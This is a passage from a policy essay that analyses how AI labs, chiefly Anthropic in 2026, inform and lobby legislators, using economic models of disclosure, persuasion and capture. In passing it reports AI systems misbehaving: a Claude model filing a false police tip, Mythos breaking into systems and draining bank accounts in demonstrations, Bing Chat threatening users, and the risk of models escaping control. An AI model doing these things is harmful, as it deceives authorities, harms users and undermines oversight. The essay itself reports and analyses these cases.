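Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), was a more deliberate signal. It proposes five principles for AI legislation and presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The company held back new frontier models from general release until it had better tools for catching misuse, and limited internal use of one model during further testing.

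The cost fell on Anthropic's shareholders and customers, and Amodei bore only part of it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to recover some of the lost time. Outsiders also can't easily check that Anthropic would otherwise have started in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are not obvious. If a chip shortage would have caused the delay anyway, for example, the delay would be no evidence of what the company believes.

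Safety measures can also be profitable. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut in November, critics from several camps signed a statement accusing it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of the company's responsible practices, and that rivals took more interest in those practices when they heard this from candidates. He hopes that such pressures will raise standards across the industry. But the profitable measures that rivals are most likely to copy are weaker evidence of a company's beliefs than unprofitable ones.

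Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make later models more capable, whereas Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). This gap is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. A cynical company might choose the shorter wait, but so might a sincere one, because a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would hold them back too. The delay is moderately good evidence that Anthropic's leaders think the risks are serious, but it doesn't show whether their five principles would reduce those risks.

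### Evidence that a lab can withhold but not fake

Costs matter less if a lab can prove what it says. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied senders who can hide evidence but cannot falsify it. Suppose every lab has run a safety test scored from 0 to 100, and all scores are equally likely. Legislators treat a lab better the higher they think its score is. If legislators assumed that a silent lab had scored the average, 50, every lab with a higher score would publish. The silent labs would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only a lab that scored 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Legislators learn every result without requiring disclosure, because they treat silence as bad news.

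This breaks down if legislators don't know whether a lab has a result, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose only 75 labs in 100 have run the test. In equilibrium, the 25 labs that score below 33 stay silent. Their average score is about 17, but legislators can't tell them from the 25 labs that never ran the test, which would average 50. Together the silent labs average about 33, so a lab that scored 20 looks better by staying silent. Doubt about whether the lobbyist was informed helped it communicate in Austen-Smith's cheap-talk model, but here the same doubt lets labs withhold bad results without being identified.

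The dispute over Anthropic's incidents on government websites is largely about why the company did not tell officials about them between Amodei's late-September meeting with Trump and its disclosure on 8 October. The official who accused Anthropic of hiding the ball implied that it already had the evidence. Anthropic replied that it reported the incidents once its reviews were complete, which implies that the evidence was not ready earlier. Curi adds that AI companies did not find the administration's reporting process straightforward and wanted more clarity about it.

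We don't know when Anthropic's staff first recognised the incidents or how sure they were. Investigating an unconfirmed early alert could reasonably take some weeks, but the company could have told officials that it was investigating. One case suggests that part of the delay came before any review. In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the police objected to a two-month delay in both detecting and reporting it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). A company can't disclose incidents it hasn't noticed, though it is responsible for how well it looks for them. Anthropic eventually published an account, which is evidence against a plan to hide the incidents permanently but doesn't settle whether it chose the timing.

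Outside evaluators can confirm that evidence exists. METR, a group that tests advanced AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

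In Grossman and Milgrom's model, a reader who knows that a lab is withholding evidence should assume the worst. Anthropic's reason, if true, weakens that conclusion, because a lab may also withhold favourable evidence to avoid helping competitors. In the test-score example, if publishing harms a lab as much as losing 10 points would, every lab that scores below 20 keeps quiet, even when legislators know that all of them have results. Anthropic's reason is plausible for details of how to speed up AI research, but it is also convenient, and readers can't check how much of the redacted material it covers. Readers who trust METR can still rely on its conclusion, because METR had seen the evidence. METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration, so it was at least willing to publish findings that the company might not like.

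### What disclosure laws change

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, including outside evaluation, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents.

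Legislators can use a published framework to see which tests a lab ought to have run, and be more suspicious when the lab doesn't mention the results. In Dye's model, if the share of labs known to have a result rises from 75% to 99%, the score below which labs hide their results falls from 33 to about 9. A duty to report goes further because, if everyone obeys it, silence means that no reportable incident has come to light. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which raises the cost of lying in the way Kartik describes.

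The deadlines would not settle every dispute like the one in October. Both laws cover only critical safety incidents, so a lab can argue that an incident was not serious enough, or that it had not yet established what happened. The reports also go to state authorities, and members of Congress may not see them. A first violation of the RAISE Act costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company it covers, which may be less than a lab would lose from bad publicity. Whistleblower protection helps by making hidden incidents more likely to come out. It also makes warnings like Coxon's less risky to give, so legislators should hear more of them but can infer less about the sincerity of each one.

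### When the lab chooses the test

A lab can report every result truthfully and still shape the legislator's decision by choosing what to test. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out the limits of this influence in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Suppose a legislator thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being safe and will approve it only if that chance is at least 50%. The legislator never approves without a test, and approves 30% of the time with a perfect one.

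The lab can win approval more often with a less accurate test. Out of 100 such models, 30 are safe and 70 are dangerous. The lab chooses a test that all 30 safe models pass, along with 30 of the dangerous ones. Half of the 60 models that pass are safe, which just meets the legislator's 50% cut-off, so the lab wins approval 60% of the time. It can't do better, because if any more dangerous models passed, fewer than half of the passing models would be safe and a pass would no longer be enough for approval. In general, the lab's best chance of approval is the prior divided by the cut-off, here 0.3/0.5.

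The legislator knows exactly how lenient the test is, and their beliefs are correct. But on average they gain nothing from the test, because the 30 good approvals only just make up for the 30 bad ones, which a perfect test would have prevented.

This result requires *commitment*, meaning that the lab must choose the test before it knows the outcome, and the legislator must see the outcome whatever it is. A rehearsed demonstration breaks both conditions. If the lab runs the test privately and invites the legislator only after finding a version of it that the model passes, all 100 models will appear to pass. A pass then leaves the chance that the model is safe at 30%. A legislator who understands this will refuse approval, but one who doesn't may approve a dangerous model.

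The same arithmetic applies to a lab that wants to cause alarm. If a legislator sees a 30% chance that a model is dangerous and will act at 50%, the lab can choose a test that leads the legislator to act 60% of the time. Anthropic's closed-door demonstration of its Mythos model in June 2026 can be read as such a test. In an interview published by Punchbowl News on 26 June, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, said that the model, on Anthropic's instructions, had found a security flaw in a bank and drained accounts, and that it could then fix the flaw.

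The story became less precise as other outlets repeated it. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) presented a 30-second plan for kidnapping a lawmaker as part of Anthropic's demonstration. The Punchbowl sentence it quoted attributes the plan only to "one unspecified model", so the model may not have been Mythos or even one of Anthropic's. Two days later, The News International's *'It's scary'* (2026) combined Garbarino's remarks with technical details of software flaws Mythos had found, which makes it hard to tell what he saw. The public accounts of the demonstration therefore rest mainly on one legislator's recollection.

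If Garbarino described it correctly, the demonstration was good evidence that the model could carry out this kind of attack, because rehearsal can't give a model an ability it lacks. But Anthropic could have chosen an easy target, and a single success doesn't show how often the model fails. The bank was presumably a simulation, so the strength of its defences matters a great deal. If the demonstration would have looked much the same whether those defences were strong or weak, it should not change a legislator's estimate of the danger to real banks by much.

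Anthropic's motive is also unclear. According to Kahn (2026), export controls had kept Mythos offline for two weeks when the Commerce Department agreed to relax them, on the day Punchbowl's report appeared. If the demonstration took place while the controls were in force, frightening a committee chair was an odd way to seek their removal. Showing the model repairing the flaw makes more sense, because it supports the argument that defenders need access.

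The demonstration scared Garbarino, but it is less clear that it changed what he did. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," he said. He backed a federal framework proposed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which he might have supported anyway. A committee could learn more from the next demonstration by having an independent tester choose the target beforehand and report every attempt, including failures.

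## How reliance on lab expertise can become capture

*Capture* occurs when an industry's efforts shift policy away from the public interest and towards that industry, so relying on labs for information about AI is not by itself capture. In a 2006 review of the economic literature, Ernesto Dal Bó distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, in which regulated companies manipulate the agencies that should control them, from a broad one, which covers special interests' influence on any state action. Only the broad sense includes influence on legislators.

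The political scientist Daniel Carpenter proposed that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this and worked for it. Showing that a rule matches an industry's wishes is not enough. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) repeats this warning for AI. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both support the Massachusetts bill on catastrophic risks, but its passage would not be evidence of capture if the public also benefited.

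Capture can also produce rules that are too strict. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking such rules by using safety concerns to shut out competitors. The framework Anthropic proposed in June 2026 doesn't fit that accusation well, because it would exempt most smaller rivals. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, it would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

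### When listening does harm

In the basic models, a rational legislator does no worse on average by listening to a biased lab, because they can always ignore what it says. Any harm from listening must therefore come from something these models leave out.

A legislator may believe the lab without correcting for its bias, but this can still lead to better decisions than scepticism does. Without a briefing, the senator who has to set a testing period between 0 and 100 days sets 50 and is typically off by 29 days (the square root of the average squared miss). If the lab wants 20 fewer days than the senator does, a sceptical senator who learns as much as possible from the lab's rough claims is typically off by 25. A senator who simply does what the lab recommends is never off by more than 20. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that, for this reason, handing a decision to a biased expert can be better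 than asking for the expert's advice.

The credulous senator still tests models for less time than a fully informed one would. If the senator wants what is best for the public, this outcome looks like capture compared with perfect information, but like an improvement compared with ignorance. A bias of 40 days would make the outcome worse than ignorance too. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to specify what legislators would have known and done without the lab.

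In 2010, the law professor Wendy Wagner described a different problem, *information capture*, in which regulated companies gain control through the volume and technical complexity of the information they submit. This can hurt even a rational official, because federal agencies have to consider public comments before issuing a rule, and a court may overturn the rule if they overlook an important one. A company can therefore use up an agency's time by submitting more, while groups with fewer experts struggle to follow the debate. Volume probably matters less in Congress, because senators can leave a 200-page briefing unread.

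Capture can also include control over which information legislators receive, and that matters more there. A lenient test chosen by the lab, like the one in the earlier example, does harm if it replaces an accurate one. This could happen, for instance, when a committee that gets free results from labs sees no need to pay for its own.

Keith Schnakenberg found in a 2017 model of legislative voting that truthful information can also hurt a group of rational legislators. Suppose three senators vote by majority on a bill that a lab wants. The bill will benefit two of their states by 1 unit each and cost the third 3 units, but the senators don't know which state will lose. Each expects to lose a third of a unit, so all three vote no. If the lab truthfully tells them which state will lose, the other two senators vote yes and the bill passes. This happens whichever state loses, so on average all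 three senators would do better if none of them listened.

### Legislative subsidy and Anthropic's draft bill

Lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that this is because they usually aim to help allies rather than to change minds. Legislators care about more issues than their staff can handle, while lobbyists specialise in a few. By providing analysis, draft text and news of what other offices plan, lobbyists let allies do more of what they already wanted to do. Helping an opponent would be self-defeating, and an undecided legislator might waste the help.

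Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and always spends 30% of it on AI. If a lobbyist saves the office 20 hours of work, it will put 6 of those hours into AI and 14 into other issues. The lobbyist would do better to help an office that spends 80% of its time on AI, which would put 16 of the 20 hours into AI. Or the lobbyist can work alongside the staff, adding an hour for every hour they spend on AI, so that the first office's 30 hours become 60 hours of work. Hall and Deardorff think this last arrangement, which resembles a matching grant, is closer to how lobbyists work with an office.

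On this account, a lab could have a large effect on legislation without changing any legislator's beliefs, because it affects which bills get written and how well. That could become capture if labs supplied much more help than anyone else. But Hall and Deardorff expect public interest groups to get access in the same way, even without money for campaigns, because their research is useful to allied legislators.

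Anthropic offered this kind of help in 2026 by circulating a confidential draft of an AI safety bill on Capitol Hill, which Politico published on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said policymakers had wanted to know what the company's proposals would look like as a bill. He said the company had shared the text with "a small number of congressional offices that have been working on these issues", in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory well, but Politico did not identify the offices, so outsiders can't tell whether they were Anthropic's allies.

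Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The labs could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Commerce could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

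Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim's main objections in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) are that evaluators would certify themselves and that Commerce would find it very hard to block a model. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim did think the draft's security rules and treatment of automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

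Cimino replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but he accepted that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody ever does. The damage thresholds came from California law, and he thought it was probably time to reconsider them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Mowshowitz was unpersuaded and said the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

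By Carpenter's test, the draft shows effort and intention, but no shift in policy. The public interest is also in dispute. Export controls had shut down two of Anthropic's models that summer, which gave the company an obvious private reason to want judicial review, but that review might also protect the public from arbitrary decisions. Congress did not simply adopt the company's position, either. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), none of the three major proposals before Congress on 4 December, including a revised FRONTIER Act, would override stronger state laws.

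One way to measure Anthropic's influence would be to compare its draft with the text of the eventual law. *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy* (Wen, 2024) did this for a model bill that ride-hailing companies promoted to all 50 US states. Lobbying did more to get the companies' text into state law where legislators had fewer resources to gather their own information, where there was less public discussion, and where opponents lobbied less. Similar wording can be misleading, though, because a federal law with Anthropic's damage thresholds might have copied them directly from California. The one-sided instruction to the court is more distinctive, so finding it in the law would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence.

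### Legislators who relay what they hear

A lab that briefs only allies may still persuade other legislators, because the allies can pass on what they learn. In Schnakenberg's model, when access is costly, interest groups prefer to give information to sympathetic legislators who can persuade the rest. *Persuasive Lobbying and the Value of Connections* (Awad and Minaudier, 2025) studies a group that can withhold evidence about a reform but cannot fake it. The group may publish the evidence or show it privately to one legislator, who can endorse the reform to colleagues. That legislator must be easy enough to persuade, but close enough to the colleagues that they trust the endorsement.

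A simple example shows how the two requirements interact. Suppose a reform's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the median legislator, whose vote decides the outcome, wants it only if its quality is at least 0.7. If the lab had to present its evidence at a public hearing, the reform would pass 30% of the time. Suppose instead that the lab privately briefs an ally who wants and endorses the reform whenever its quality is above 0.4. Colleagues who hear the endorsement expect a quality of 0.7, which is just enough for the median legislator, so the reform passes 60% of the time. An even closer ally, who would accept a quality of 0.3, would not help the lab, because their endorsement would raise colleagues' estimate only to 0.65.

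The strategy works only if the lab shares even its strongest evidence only with the ally. If it published that evidence, colleagues would infer that an endorsement without published evidence meant a weaker case. A legislator who hears a colleague vouch for a lab's claim should therefore ask why the lab hasn't published the evidence, although with AI there may be a good security reason.

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. An anonymous official later gave a narrower account, reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Mythos had identified certain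 vulnerabilities within hours in a joint test by Anthropic and US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

The difference matters because finding a vulnerability is easier than using it to break in. The NSA declined to comment, so the public can't tell whether Rudd or Warner overstated the result or the official understated it. I see no sign that Anthropic was lobbying through Warner, but the episode shows how relaying a claim can change its weight. Senators might discount Anthropic's own account of how powerful its model is because the company sells it, but they have less reason to discount a general's. Most senators would also find it hard to check a claim about classified systems.

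### What studies have measured

Researchers have mostly studied access and money, because it is hard to observe what lobbyists tell policymakers. Bombardini and Trebbi (2019), in *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, add that companies often lobby to keep the law as it is, so even complete success may produce no visible change. They conclude that economists have not settled whether lobbying is good or bad for the public overall.

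Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi compared the value of expertise and connections in a 2014 study of US federal lobbying from 1999 to 2008. When politicians moved to new committees, connected lobbyists tended to follow them to the new issues, which specialists would have had little reason to do. Politicians of both parties did listen to some experts, but lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise. In a 2012 study, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office, though their knowledge of policy presumably hadn't changed. These results don't show that information is unimportant, because connections may be valuable partly by making information credible.

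Money can also affect who gets to inform legislators. In a field experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. The people attending were all campaign donors, but the organisation revealed this only to a random selection of the offices. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment is strong evidence that donations buy access, but it did not test whether the meetings changed policy.

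There is less research on capture in AI policy. In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture policy. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, and nine mentioned managing information. These counts reflect the experts' concerns at the time and don't measure how often capture occurred.

Tran and colleagues measured the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. At the same length, comments from universities, government bodies, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often. One would expect the opposite if companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material. About half of business comments cited the company's own work, and other groups cited their own work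 at a rate that was not reliably different.

This is evidence against one form of information capture, but it has limited bearing on lab briefings. The businesses were companies of all kinds, and they submitted their comments publicly to agencies, so the findings may not apply to labs' private conversations with legislators. Citations are also an imperfect measure of information, because a lab's most influential claim may be about an unreleased model, for which there is nothing to cite. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may also rely on their associations to provide some of the evidence.

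### Demanding evidence as a way to delay

A company can influence policy by asking for more evidence as well as by supplying it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares some calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to postpone regulation. Companies control much of the evidence about their own systems. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Casper and colleagues also found that one prominent article calling for evidence-based policy had 17 authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that it did not disclose. Those affiliations are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

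The burden of proof affects how much evidence labs have reason to produce. If legislators will act only once someone proves that a model is dangerous, a lab with worrying results can avoid regulation by saying nothing. If the lab must instead show that a model is safe before releasing it, it can't release the model without presenting evidence.

Acting on weak evidence can also do harm. After the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders warned that this would take good defensive tools away from Americans. Many signatories use AI models for security work, which gave them both a stake in the decision and knowledge that officials needed.

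Casper and colleagues answer that the first rules should help governments find and study risks. This seems right for rules that only require labs to test their models and report the results, since such rules cost relatively little and produce the missing evidence. Demanding strong evidence is easier to justify before banning a model, provided the law can change as evidence accumulates. Hashim's most serious objection to Anthropic's draft may therefore be that it would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With many state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

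### Expertise that Congress controls

Congress could rely less on labs if it had more technical staff. It once had an Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995, when the office had 143 full-time staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has had a team for science and technology assessment since 2019, and the Congressional Research Service also advises members. Both can explain a technology and assess published evidence, but they would find it harder to judge a lab's unreleased model without access to it. Congress also has its own lawyers to draft bills, so a member's office doesn't need a lab to write the legal text. It is more likely to need help deciding what a bill should require.

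Even rough knowledge among congressional staff would help. Suppose they could establish only whether the right testing period was above or below 50 days. If the lab wanted 20 fewer days than the senator, the senator's typical miss would fall from 25 days to 14, even though the lab could no longer credibly add anything. Their disagreement would be too large compared with the remaining uncertainty. If the lab wanted only 5 fewer days, it could still add something, and the typical miss would fall from about 13 days to 9. Wen's results from the states are consistent with this.

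Independent advisers could supply knowledge that permanent staff lack, though many academics have ties to the industry. Casper and colleagues cite research by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla in which a large majority of the computer science faculty studied had worked for large technology companies or received money from them. Congress could require advisers to disclose such ties rather than exclude everyone who has them, because people who have worked in a lab may know best which questions to ask.

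Outside evaluators with access to the models would help most with unreleased systems, but their independence depends on who hires them. Anthropic's draft bans payment by result, but an evaluator who annoys a lab may still not get the next contract. If the Commerce Department assigned evaluators and paid them from a fee on all large developers, the labs would still bear the cost but could not choose the most lenient evaluator.
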